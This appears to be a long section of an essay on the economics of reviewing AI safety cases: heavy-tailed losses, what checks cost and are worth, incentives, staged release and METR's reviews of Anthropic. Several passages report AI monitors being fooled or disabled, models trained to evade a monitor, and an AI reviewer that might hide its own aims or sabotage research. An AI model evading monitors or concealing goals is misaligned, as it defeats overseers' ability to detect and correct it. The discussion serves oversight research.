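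Suppose losses from the example release have a tail index of 0.5 and cannot exceed $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. At this index, the average loss is the square root of the product of the minimum and maximum losses, or about $316 billion. The standard becomes $100 million divided by $316 billion, or about 0.03%.

The reviewer's 0.5% probability that the model is unsafe is now far too high for her to accept it. With the same independent checks as before, each of which catches 60% of unsafe models, that probability would fall to 0.037% after three passes and 0.016% after four, so the model has to pass four before she can accept. It has about an 81% chance of doing so, and nearly one safe model in five would fail at least one check. Even after allowing for unsafe models that pass all four, the checks are together worth about $41 million, and at $1 million each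 they cost at most $4 million.

The result depends heavily on the limit:

| Largest possible loss | Average at index 0.5 | Standard | Clean checks needed | Average at index 1.1 | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $32 billion | 0.32% | 1 | $5.5 billion | 1.8% |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | 0.10% | 2 | $6.6 billion | 1.5% |
| $100 trillion | $316 billion | 0.032% | 4 | $7.5 billion | 1.3% |
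| $1 quadrillion | $1 trillion | 0.010% | 5 | $8.2 billion | 1.2% |
| $10 quadrillion | $3.2 trillion | 0.0032% | 6 | $8.8 billion | 1.1% |
| No limit | infinite | 0 | no number is enough | $11 billion | 0.9% |

The larger limits are not absurd, because at $1 million per life, the deaths of everyone alive would cost about $8 quadrillion, without counting future generations.

Weitzman (2009) made this point to his critics in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. Anyone can remove the infinity, he wrote, but the finite number that replaces it depends on obscure details of how they cut off the tail. The same is true in the example, where the $316 billion average assumes that no disaster can cost more than $100 trillion. If worse disasters can happen but count as $100 trillion each, because the world has no more to lose, the average doubles to about $631 billion and four clean checks are barely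 enough.

Attitudes to risk matter as much as the limit does. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates that a moderately risk-averse society should accept at most about a 0.0028% chance of immediate extinction in return for AI that raises economic growth to 30% a year. The acceptable chance is much higher if risk aversion is low.

Nordhaus suggested a useful way to test whether a decision depends on the tail. Suppose planners prepare for any earthquake with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, and therefore ban building within 100 metres of a fault. They can repeat the analysis for rarer earthquakes, with chances of 0.1% and 0.01%. If the distance soon stops changing, they can set the tail aside. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, the policy depends on the tail. In the table, the verdict at index 1.1 is the same in every row because the reviewer's 0.5% always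 meets the standard, so she can use the average without knowing the limit. At index 0.5 the number of checks keeps rising, so she can't use the average unless she knows the limit.

A heavy tail also makes a shared blind spot much more serious. If 20% of unsafe models are undetectable by any check, clean results cannot bring the chance that a model is unsafe below about 0.1%, which is three times the standard for a $100 trillion limit.

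### Ignoring very small probabilities

Another reply is that a sensible person ignores tiny chances, however bad the outcome. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714. A reviewer following him could disregard any level of loss that the release has less than a one in 100,000 chance of exceeding.

In the example release, with an index of 0.5 and no limit on losses, this rule makes the average loss finite. If the release has a 0.5% chance of being unsafe, she would ignore losses above $250 trillion. One clean check would lower that cutoff to about $45 trillion, even though it provides no information about how large a disaster could be. She could accept after two clean checks, but she would need only one check with a threshold of one in 10,000 and four with a threshold of one in a million. No evidence could establish which threshold is right, so the rule has the same weakness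 as the limit on losses. Weitzman objected to cutoffs like this in climate economics, where analysts were in effect setting small, uncertain probabilities to exactly zero.

The simplest version of the rule also fails because anyone can divide an outcome finely enough to make every part improbable, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. The chance that a disaster costs between $3.00 billion and $3.01 billion is tiny, and so is the chance of any other range that narrow, so a reviewer who ignored every such range would ignore disasters altogether. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by discounting the extreme ends of the whole range of outcomes, as the reviewer did above.

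Even the repaired rule gives strange results near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is one in a million. One model has a 1.1 in a million chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, and another has a 0.9 in a million chance of killing everyone. The rule gives some weight to the first danger and none to the second, so it favours the second model.

Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of comparing risks has uncomfortable implications. They imagine a dying woman who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years, and then keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and reduce the chance of getting them by 0.1% of its current value. Every trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them her ticket has less than one chance in 10^21 of giving her an unimaginably long life, and she dies that night. They call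 a theory "reckless" if it implies that she should make every trade, and "timid" if it implies that she should stop somewhere, because at that point no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a slightly lower chance of winning it. The only other way out is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

The same choice arises with harms. A reviewer who averages over unlimited losses is reckless. She would accept any certain loss to avoid even a tiny chance of a large enough one. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, calls this view fanaticism. If she discounts small probabilities or puts a ceiling on how bad an outcome can be, she is timid. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity especially hard to defend for harms, since another year of suffering doesn't seem less bad because many years came before it. A ceiling on badness would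 also make the importance of a disaster depend on distant events. If enough terrible things had happened in other galaxies, the total might already be near the ceiling, and a catastrophe on Earth would add little to it.

These objections apply to a ceiling on how much harm matters, not to a factual limit on how much harm a model could do. If a reviewer can show that a model could damage only one company's accounts, she is justified in leaving global catastrophe out of her estimate. She should therefore prefer limits she can defend as facts, and say openly when she has to choose one for convenience.

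### When refusing is dangerous too

Refusing a release may also lead to a catastrophe, because users may turn to a more reckless developer, or the world may lose a tool that would have helped stop a pandemic. Weitzman himself asked how to compare the heavy tail of climate change with the heavy tails of proposed remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering. Society can't treat each possible catastrophe as if it were the only one. Pindyck pointed out that if there were twelve, and each seemed by itself to justify spending 10% of national income, the total would be 120%.

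Suppose refusing the example release has a chance r of causing a disaster, with the same average loss L as releasing an unsafe model. Refusing then has an expected loss of rL, which raises the standard from B/L to r + B/L. As L grows without limit, B/L shrinks to zero, so the standard approaches r and the better choice is the one less likely to end in disaster. If r is 0.1%, the standard never falls below 0.1%, however heavy the tail, and two clean checks are always enough. This seems to me the most convincing answer to the worry that heavy tails would forbid everything.

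The risk of a disaster from refusing a release substantially raises the acceptable risk from approving it only if the two disasters are about equally heavy-tailed. Suppose the tail index is 0.5 for an unsafe release and 1.1 for a refusal, with losses from each capped at $100 trillion. The average losses are then $316 billion and $7.5 billion. A 0.1% risk of disaster from refusing raises the acceptable risk from approving only from 0.032% to 0.034%, and the reviewer still needs four clean checks. A reviewer should give refusal a heavy tail only if someone can describe how refusing this release would lead to a disaster of that size.

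### What to do when the average is unreliable

If the verdict changes every time the reviewer moves the limit, she needs a rule that doesn't use the average. *A Satisficing Framework for Environmental Policy Under Model Uncertainty* starts from the same difficulty in climate policy and argues that no single set of prior probabilities can capture the uncertainty. Satisficing means looking for an option that is good enough, instead of the one that is best on average.

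For a reviewer, one such rule is a set of fixed limits that tighten as the harm grows. They have to tighten faster than in proportion. If a loss ten times as large had to be only ten times less likely, a model could meet every limit and still have an infinite expected loss, as with a tail index of 1. Suppose she makes each limit about thirty times stricter than the last:

| Loss above | Highest acceptable chance | Example release at index 2 | At index 1.1 | At index 0.5 |
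|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 630 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 6,300 |

The release meets every limit at index 2. At index 1.1 it would pass the B/L standard but meets only the first limit, because the limits are stricter than that standard about large losses. A model exactly at every limit, with the same pattern continuing above $1 trillion, would have an expected loss of $30 million, well below the $100 million benefit.

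Like other fixed limits, these don't account for the benefit of the release. But they don't require knowing the largest possible loss, and they show which sizes of harm the developer hasn't ruled out. No test could show directly that a model has less than a one in 3 million chance of causing a trillion-dollar loss. The developer would have to make a causal argument, for example by showing that such a loss requires an ability the model lacks or access it won't have.

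The other approach is to accept only under conditions that limit the possible loss. Weitzman thought the only legitimate way to avoid his theorem's conclusion was to have strong prior knowledge that restricts the total damage, and a developer can sometimes create that knowledge. It might keep the model away from laboratory equipment and payment systems, or limit how many copies can run at once. With an index of 0.5, conditions that kept any loss below $100 billion would reduce the average loss to $10 billion and return the standard to 1%. The reviewer could then accept at 0.5% without another check, even if the conditions removed almost half of the release's benefit. A limit on the developer's legal liability would not do this, because it changes who pays for a disaster without reducing the damage.

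Insurance can't replace such conditions either. Insurers normally sell many policies so that premiums from customers who have no losses cover the claims of those who do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* explains that this fails when the loss distribution has a heavy enough tail, because one loss can far exceed all the premiums, and each new policy adds more exposure to catastrophe than money to pay for it.

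The reviewer must also ask whether the conditions will hold. If they have a 10% chance of failing when an unsafe model causes a disaster, and losses could then reach $100 trillion, the average loss rises to about $41 billion. The standard falls to 0.25%, and she needs one clean check after all. If losses had no limit once the conditions failed, any chance of failure would make the average infinite again.

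Conditions are most reliable when someone can still step in after things start to go wrong. Weitzman doubted that governments could wait and see with climate change, because about 35% of any carbon dioxide added to the air is still there a century later. An AI developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers if it notices the problem in time, but it can't take back a model it has published for anyone to download.

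## Putting a price on verification

So far each check of the example release has cost $1 million, a round number chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Real checks cost from a few hundred dollars to tens of millions, and the reviewers' pay can be a small part of the total.

### What a check costs

METR's budget and staff count give a rough cost for the review of Google DeepMind's safety case, which took about four person-months. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a charity database entry, gives METR's annual operating budget as around $8.2 million in 2025. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) puts its staff at 30 in April 2026. That is about $270,000 per person per year, so four person-months would cost about $90,000. METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which took two and a half people eleven weeks, would cost about $145,000. Both figures are probably too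 low, because the budget is older than the staff count and leaves out the free use of models that METR gets from developers. Even if the true costs were three times higher, each review would cost less than $500,000.

Standard tests are cheaper still. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that running one AI agent through eight sets of tasks costs a median of roughly $800 in fees. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, costs several hundred dollars, and a pass through a set with longer tasks cost more than $2,200 on the most expensive model. Such prices already limit the evidence. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tested each model only once, following the practice of an older benchmark, whose designers probably chose it because a run could cost thousands of dollars.

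Showing that failures are rare costs far more. At very roughly a dollar per task, three million clean tasks would cost $3 million, and the developer would have to pay again for the next version of the model. *EarlyEval* reduces the cost by predicting from an agent's first steps whether it will succeed, then stopping the run. That is fine for ranking agents, but a reviewer looking for a rare dangerous act could cut off the steps in which it happens. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much testing a developer paid for. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that 57 of 61 published test set-ups did not document any limit on cost.

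Access costs both the developer and the reviewer money. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors its AI agents. Anthropic had to give the researcher access to internal systems, and its staff presumably had to answer questions. The reviewer also has to protect whatever it learns. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public AI models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

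A developer will count the risk of a leak as a cost of the review. If a review has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing secrets worth $1 billion to the company, the expected cost is $1 million. The public's loss may be different. A leaked training method hurts the developer but helps its rivals, so the public may lose little, unless it is dangerous for those rivals to move faster. A stolen model or leaked instructions for an attack could do far more harm to the public than to the company.

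Some checks are not yet available at any price. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance, the highest of which would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

Delay can cost more than everything else combined. If the $100 million benefit of the example release is one year's benefit, each week of delay costs about $1.9 million, more than six times what the third check is worth by itself. A review that delayed the release by three months, the length of the DeepMind review, would cost $25 million in lost benefit and only about $90,000 in staff time. Even the first check, worth $24.7 million, would not justify a delay that long.

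If the DeepMind reviewers had worked full time instead of one day a week, however, they would have finished in about three weeks, and the delay would have cost $5.5 million. Using part-time reviewers therefore costs an organisation more than it saves if a release is waiting for them. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to want a quick review cycle but leave open whether one is possible, since their three months covered only one round of criticism, with no reply from DeepMind. The cheapest remedy is to start the review before the model is finished, because work done during training does not delay the release.

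### Why the benefit is harder to price

A reviewer can total the cost of a check from invoices, but she has to estimate how many unsafe models it would catch. In the example release, each percentage point of the detection rate is worth about $500,000. The first check, which catches 60% of unsafe models, is worth $24.7 million. It would be worth nothing if it caught only 10% and about $40 million if it caught 90%. If it still caught 60% but wrongly failed 20% of safe models instead of 5%, it would be worth about $10 million.

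Nobody learns these rates from ordinary practice, because flaws that a review misses usually stay hidden, and those that are found may be found by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. For eleven months, the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 people gave feedback on the models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging of suspicious requests. Anthropic published an earlier risk report in February, while the filters were still off, and had not considered those platforms as a source of risk. It later wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely, but one discovery doesn't show how many others there are.

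The value of a check also rises with the loss it might prevent, and people's estimates of that loss differ by a factor of ten or more. If an unsafe model would do $5 billion of harm instead of $10 billion, the first check is worth $9.7 million. At $20 billion it is worth about $55 million, so two reviewers who agree on what the check can do may still differ fivefold on how much to pay for it.

A method built for one model may also work for later ones. Suppose a new test costs $30 million to develop and $1 million each time a reviewer uses it, and each release it is used on yields $24.7 million in value. The test would lose money on one release but gain about $17 million over two, so a reviewer who prices each case separately would never build it. The benefit can also go to other organizations. METR has publicly released Hawk, its software for running very large numbers of tests, and at least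 one government unit uses it. METR paid to develop Hawk, but much of the benefit goes to others.

But methods become less useful as models improve. Most of the tasks behind METR's best-known measurements take people eight hours or less. According to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), the best models could already complete many of these tasks by late 2025, and METR was building longer ones. Anthropic's clearest tests of ability also no longer detect improvements. A reviewer who spreads the cost of a method over ten future models should first ask whether it will still work after the first few.

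### Measuring what a review misses

Planting flaws is the most direct way to measure a review's detection rate. Someone takes a sound safety case, removes an assumption or swaps in results from the wrong version of the filter, and gives it to reviewers who don't know what has changed. Some cases should have no planted flaw, since a team that objects to everything would otherwise score perfectly.

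A small trial would measure a team's detection rate only roughly. If the team finds 12 of 20 planted flaws, the 95% range for its detection rate is about 36% to 81%. If it catches unsafe models at the same rate, its review of the example release is worth between $13 million and $35 million. Finding 60 of 100 flaws would narrow this to about $20 million to $30 million. Even the small trial would usefully rule out a detection rate of 10%, at which the review would be worthless.

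At $90,000 per review, putting one team through 20 doctored cases would cost about $1.8 million, slightly less than the cost of delaying the example release by a week. It would also take 80 person-months of skilled work, which may be the greater obstacle. Planting several flaws in each case would save time, but the reviewers would soon become suspicious. The measured rate will probably be too high, because the people who invent the flaws can plant only mistakes they have thought of, and nobody at Anthropic had thought of the feedback platforms.

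Alternatively, two teams can review the same real case independently, and the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of each team's detection rate. Like comparing two people's lists of defeaters, this method will overestimate how often the teams detect flaws that are hard for everyone to see. But the flaws are real, and the second team's work also improves the review.

Anthropic came close to this in 2025, when its internal stress-testing team and METR both reviewed its report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic published both reviews and largely agreed with them, but the team that wrote the report did not endorse every concern and thought more discussion would have resolved some disagreements. Such disagreements would complicate any count, because somebody has to decide which objections are real flaws before working out what share each team found.

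Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent studies of audit quality. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees company accountants, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The new body could run trials with planted flaws and publish each review team's score. Reviewers could then charge for their skill at finding flaws, which they can hardly prove today.

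### Why a developer may pay for no checks at all

Even if everyone knew what a check was worth, the developer might have no reason to buy it. The $10 billion loss in the example release would fall mostly on other people. Suppose the developer receives the whole $100 million benefit but would bear only 1% of the loss. An unsafe model would then cost it $100 million, so its own standard of acceptance is $100 million divided by $100 million, or 100%. It would lose nothing on average by releasing a model that it knew to be unsafe. A check is therefore worth nothing to the developer, because no result could change its decision.

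| Share of the loss the developer bears | Its standard of acceptance | What the first check is worth to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 0 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 25% | 4% | $2.2 million |
| 50% | 2% | $9.7 million |
| 100% | 1% | $24.7 million |

The check has value only if the developer bears more than about 18% of the loss. Below that share, releasing would still be profitable on average even after a failed check.

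In practice, developers accept more checking than this predicts. Several have let METR examine unreleased models, and Anthropic has given evaluators desks and access to its internal records. A disaster could cost a developer its customers and lead to new laws restricting it, and its staff may care about people the company would never have to compensate. These motives raise the share of the loss that the developer in effect bears, but competition weakens them. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, the economist Charles Jones describes competition between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company reasons that the others will race whatever it does, and that it may be safer than they are, so it races too.

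### Making the developer pay, or someone else

Legal liability would close the gap if developers had to pay for all the harm they caused, but a company can't pay more than it owns. If the developer of the example release had $5 billion, it would bear at most half of the loss, and it would value the first check at $9.7 million instead of $24.7 million. Victims would also have to prove that the model caused the harm. A company that expects to be sued may prefer not to look for problems, in case its findings help the other side in court.

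Compulsory insurance can cover losses that the developer could not pay from its own assets. If a policy had to cover the full $10 billion, the fair premium before any check would be $50 million, since the chance that the model is unsafe is 0.5%. Passing the first check would reduce the premium to about $21 million. Failing it would raise the premium to about $570 million, far more than the release is worth, so the developer would withdraw the model. If the policy covered only $1 billion, the premium after a failure would be $57 million, and the release would still be profitable.

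Insurers may be unwilling to write the larger policy, because heavy-tailed losses can bankrupt them too. The smaller policy might still encourage checking, if insurers assumed the worst about developers who refused it. Some insurers have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks, according to Brundage and colleagues, who want governments to settle those requests quickly and, when buying AI, to require its developers to have explicit cover for such risks.

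Another remedy is to charge all developers a levy and put the money in a fund that chooses and pays the reviewers. Jones has suggested taxing the chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research, and the same tax could pay for reviews. But a levy doesn't make the developer care about the result, so the reviewer would still need the power to block the release or some other way to penalize the developer for an unfavorable verdict.

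Taxpayers and donors already pay for much of the outside checking that exists. METR gets most of its income from donations, including from foundations and Britain's AI Security Institute, and a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations even from employees of the leading AI companies. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, says that the British and American institutes and the European AI Office have to use outside expertise "simply to fulfil their basic mandates". This funding makes sense for something that benefits everyone, but it depends on politicians and donors staying interested, and it doesn't make the companies that create the risk pay.

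In the simplest arrangement, the developer hires its own auditor. American companies promised the White House that they would have this in place by the end of December 2026. It creates the plainest conflict of interest, because an auditor who refuses too many cases may not be hired again. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo and three other economists, tested how much this conflict matters in audits of factory pollution. Factories normally chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The experimenters assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution.

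The experimenters made the changes together, so it is hard to tell which did the most good. A chimney is also much easier to recheck than a safety case. But the experiment suggests that developers should not choose their own auditors, even if they pay the auditors' fees. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people moving between AI companies and auditors in either direction. They also call for urgent exploration of new payment models.

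### How much to spend in total

Some economists have asked how much society should spend in total on reducing the danger from AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, begins with the $10 million at which American regulators usually value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head in the United States. Spread over two decades, that sum would justify spending about 5% of national output every year. Jones compares this with the pandemic, when by his estimate the United States gave up about 4% of its output to reduce a risk of death of about 0.3%.

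That calculation assumes that the money would remove the danger, but in Jones's full model it might not. In the baseline, the chance that AI kills everyone is 1%, and spending a whole year's output would lower it only to 0.75%. He then ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk, the share of it that money could remove, the effectiveness of spending, the value of a life and the time before the danger arrives. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

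Spending was zero in those runs because the risk was very small or the money would have done too little. These estimates place no value on future generations. Giving some weight to one future generation of the same size raises the average to 18.4%, and letting the initial risk range up to 10% instead of 2% raises it to 20.7%. The results depend largely on the ranges Jones chose, so they are better evidence that the right amount could be very large than that it is 8%.

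*The Economics of p(doom)* similarly concludes that a society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the danger, even on the low estimates of risk associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. This figure assumes that the danger is removed completely, which no one is offering to do.

A reviewer cannot work out from either result what to pay for her next check. Jones's 8% is a total that would cover every way of reducing the risk, including safety research and slowing AI down, but the reviewer needs the value of one more check. Doubling the world's safety budget would not change what any check of the example release is worth. Even if a society spends far too little on AI safety, it can still waste money on a fourth check that could not change the verdict.

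The estimates may be most useful as a reason to test whether checks work. Jones assumes almost nothing in his model about how effective spending is, and when he allows effectiveness to be close to zero, the best budget can also be zero. A $1.8 million trial with planted flaws would provide some evidence about how well one kind of spending works, for a tiny fraction of the sums at stake.

### Too few people to do the work

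More money won't buy many more reviews soon. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, more than eight times its reported 2025 budget, but it had only about 35 staff that autumn. The DeepMind reviewers thought most review teams would need a mix of skills like theirs, which covered safety engineering, machine learning, AI testing and governance. Few people have even two of these skills. Many who do are employed by AI companies, and METR has hired from OpenAI. The companies that made the promise to the White House will all be looking for auditors at the same time.

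When reviewers are scarce, their pay understates what their time is worth. Suppose one team is free, and it can run either a third check on the example release or a first check on a similar model that nobody has reviewed. The wages are the same, but the third check is worth $0.3 million by itself and the first is worth $24.7 million, so choosing the third check wastes about $24 million. A body that oversees many developers can make this choice, unlike a reviewer employed by one company, and it should usually give every release a first check before it gives any release a third.

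### Whether AI reviewers make checks cheap

AI models can already do some of this work at a scale that people could not. When Anthropic discovered that its filters had been off, it had about 133 million exchanges to search. At one minute each, reading them would have taken 1,100 people a year. Anthropic instead had its Claude Sonnet 5 model search them, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic then set aside those from its own teams and from deliberate attempts to test the models, which left 62. Staff read these and found no clearly concerning misuse. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the model was to miss harmful conversations.

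METR also uses AI reviewers. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

The August report also includes Claude's review of Anthropic's own argument. According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, left out or needlessly redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. The model first noted that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and judged the section candid and largely faithful.

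It then made three criticisms. It called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed, so some tests had leaked into the training data. It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about its models' behaviour, when it could have published a general description. Anthropic agreed the criticisms were fair and published them, but said it had not had time to address the first two in more detail.

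An outside reviewer would have been pleased with those findings, and few outsiders get to read a company's internal messages. But the review can't replace an outsider's, because Anthropic trained the reviewer, wrote its instructions and decided whether to publish the result. If Mythos 5 had a hidden aim that the report omitted, then as the reviewer it would have had a strong reason to omit it too. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can demand an outside audit of these reports but had not done so when the August report appeared.

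Running the same model again adds little evidence. *OSWorld-Pro* ran each of its AI judges only once on agents' work, because early trials had given nearly identical average scores across three runs. That consistency also means that a judge's systematic mistakes will recur in every run. A shared blind spot covering 30% of unsafe models was enough to make a second check of the example release worthless, and copies of one AI reviewer could easily share a blind spot that large, however little they cost. Models from different companies should share fewer mistakes, although they learn from much of the same text.

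A dangerous model may also learn to get past an AI reviewer. METR found that a fairly small model could learn to fool a monitor built on the much larger GPT-4o when trained directly against it. METR's researcher inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, although monitors with access to the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately.

One large advantage of AI reviewers is that their detection rate can be measured quickly. At the pace of the DeepMind review, a human team would need more than thirty years of combined work to review a hundred safety cases with planted flaws, while an AI reviewer taking 24 minutes on each could finish in 40 hours. The cases would have to be absent from the reviewer's training data, and some should concern models from its own developer. If it found 60% of the planted flaws in rivals' cases and only 40%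 in its own developer's, readers would know how much less weight to give its favourable reviews of its own developer's cases.

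## Accepting, refusing or accepting with conditions

When no remaining check is worth doing, the reviewer has to give a verdict. She can accept the safety case, refuse it, or choose a verdict in between. Some of these intermediate verdicts need much less evidence than full acceptance.

### The possible verdicts

A reviewer accepts a safety case outright if she judges that the chance of the AI system being unsafe is low enough to meet her standard for the use the developer described. She can also accept it with limits, such as only for six months, only on the developer's own website, or only for the first 100,000 customers. She refuses it if she estimates that the chance is too high and no practical check could lower her estimate enough, or if the developer has given her no argument she can check.

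A reviewer can also ask for more evidence. This makes sense if she can name a result that would change her mind and is worth waiting for. She should also say what happens in the meantime, because asking for more evidence means refusing for now if the model is still in the laboratory and accepting for now if customers are already using it.

METR (2026) reached a verdict of this kind when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident assessment would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. METR had no power to delay the release until it had them.

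A reviewer can agree with the developer's conclusion and still find the case inadequate. Suppose the chat model's developer relies entirely on filter tests that the reviewer considers worthless, but she knows from her own tests that the model is hopeless at chemistry. She should accept the case under the B/L standard, which depends only on the probability and not on who supplied the evidence, but reject it under Buhl and colleagues' rule, because the developer hasn't argued convincingly that the model is safe.

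She can follow both rules by deciding on the model and the safety case separately. She allows this release, records that the case failed, and requires a better case for the next model, which may be good at chemistry. If she accepted the case, the developer would learn that a weak one is enough.

### Why staged acceptance needs less evidence

A smaller release doesn't automatically need less evidence. In the example release, the benefit is $100 million and an unsafe model would do $10 billion of harm, so the standard is 1%. Offering the model to only a tenth of the developer's customers cuts both the benefit and the harm by about nine-tenths, so the ratio between them stays the same and the standard is still 1%.

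Releasing in stages helps because the developer can stop. Suppose a tenth of the customers use the model for four weeks on the developer's own servers, and everyone else gets it afterwards if nothing goes wrong. An unsafe model would do $1 billion of harm in those weeks, and there is an 80% chance that someone would notice and the developer would switch it off. The wait costs about $7 million, so a safe model brings $93 million. An unsafe model costs $1 billion if someone notices and about $9.9 billion if nobody does, or about $2.8 billion on average. A staged release is therefore better than a refusal when

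(1 − p) × $93 million > p × $2.8 billion,

which means when p is below about 3.2%.

If the model has a 2% chance of being unsafe, releasing it to everyone at once would lose $100 million on average, while releasing it in stages would gain about $36 million. If the four weeks pass without incident, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to 0.4%, and the reviewer can approve the rest of the release under the ordinary 1% standard.

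A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't stage the release this way, so the 1% standard applies from the start. A reviewer who puts the chance that the model is unsafe at 3% could approve the staged release. Before approving publication, she would want the model to pass two more of the checks that each catch 60% of unsafe models.

The advantage depends on how likely the first stage is to expose an unsafe model:

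| Chance that the first stage exposes an unsafe model | Standard for a staged release |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% |
| 50% | 1.7% |
| 80% | 3.2% |
| 95% | 6.0% |
| 100% | 8.5% |

Releasing in stages can be worthwhile even for a case that already meets the 1% standard. At the reviewer's original estimate of 0.5%, releasing to everyone at once is worth $50 million on average, while releasing in stages is worth about $79 million. The wait costs more than the protection is worth only when the chance is below about 0.1%.

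The calculation assumes that people will notice the danger before it does its full damage. That is plausible for a model that gives bad medical advice, because complaints would build up. It is much less plausible for a model that helps one customer in a million make a nerve agent, because the first sign might be an attack. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats from models used inside the company, and reviewers should want that separation in every safety case.

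The developer also has to be willing to switch the model off. By the fourth week, customers may depend on it and managers may have announced the date of the full release. Before the trial starts, the reviewer should agree with the developer on which events would end it and who will decide whether one has happened.

### When to reopen a case

A reviewer who fully accepts a safety case should also list the events that would make her look at it again. The further her estimate of the risk is below the standard's limit, the stronger the new evidence has to be. If she accepted the case with a 0.5% probability that the model was unsafe, and the standard allowed 1%, she should reopen it after any news that is more than about twice as probable from an unsafe model as from a safe one. If the model had first passed two checks that lowered her estimate to 0.089%, the news would have to be about eleven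 times as probable from an unsafe model.

Other events reopen a case without any calculation because they show that one of its premises is false. One example is Anthropic's discovery that its bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months on its contractors' platforms. A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company then went back and raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

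Developers can make such events easier to recognise by listing the premises that matter most. In a February 2026 report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model, Anthropic listed claims that determined whether its assessment would also apply to later models. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR asked Anthropic to add the claim that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. If one did, Claude might have more opportunities to sabotage research there than at Anthropic, because the other company's precautions might be weaker. This premise is a good one to list because someone can periodically check whether it is still true.

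A model can also become more capable after release without changing, if people find better ways to use it. In 2025 METR thought that Anthropic's Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long software tasks with expensive supporting software, for example by producing 1,000 attempts and taking a vote. METR did not consider this a serious danger, partly because of the cost. A large fall in that cost would be a reason to reassess the danger.

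Nobody can list every such event in advance, so an acceptance should also have an expiry date. When it expires, the developer must show that the safety case still holds, even if no listed event has happened.

### METR's review of October 2025

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. METR could not block anything, but the reviews record in detail how it moved from objections to verdicts.

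The first review took about ten weeks and covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage people's work in ways that led to a catastrophe. METR sorted its objections into three grades. A "minor" issue was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A "significant" issue added real uncertainty about some claim, but METR did not think it affected the main conclusion. A "critical" issue was likely to change the main conclusion.

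An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 and 3. Neither listed a critical issue, and METR agreed that the risk was low. The drop is hard to interpret because Anthropic answered some objections outside the report and METR raised new ones along the way. It also mostly reflects improvement in the document, since Anthropic rewrote its argument during those weeks but Opus 4 did not change.

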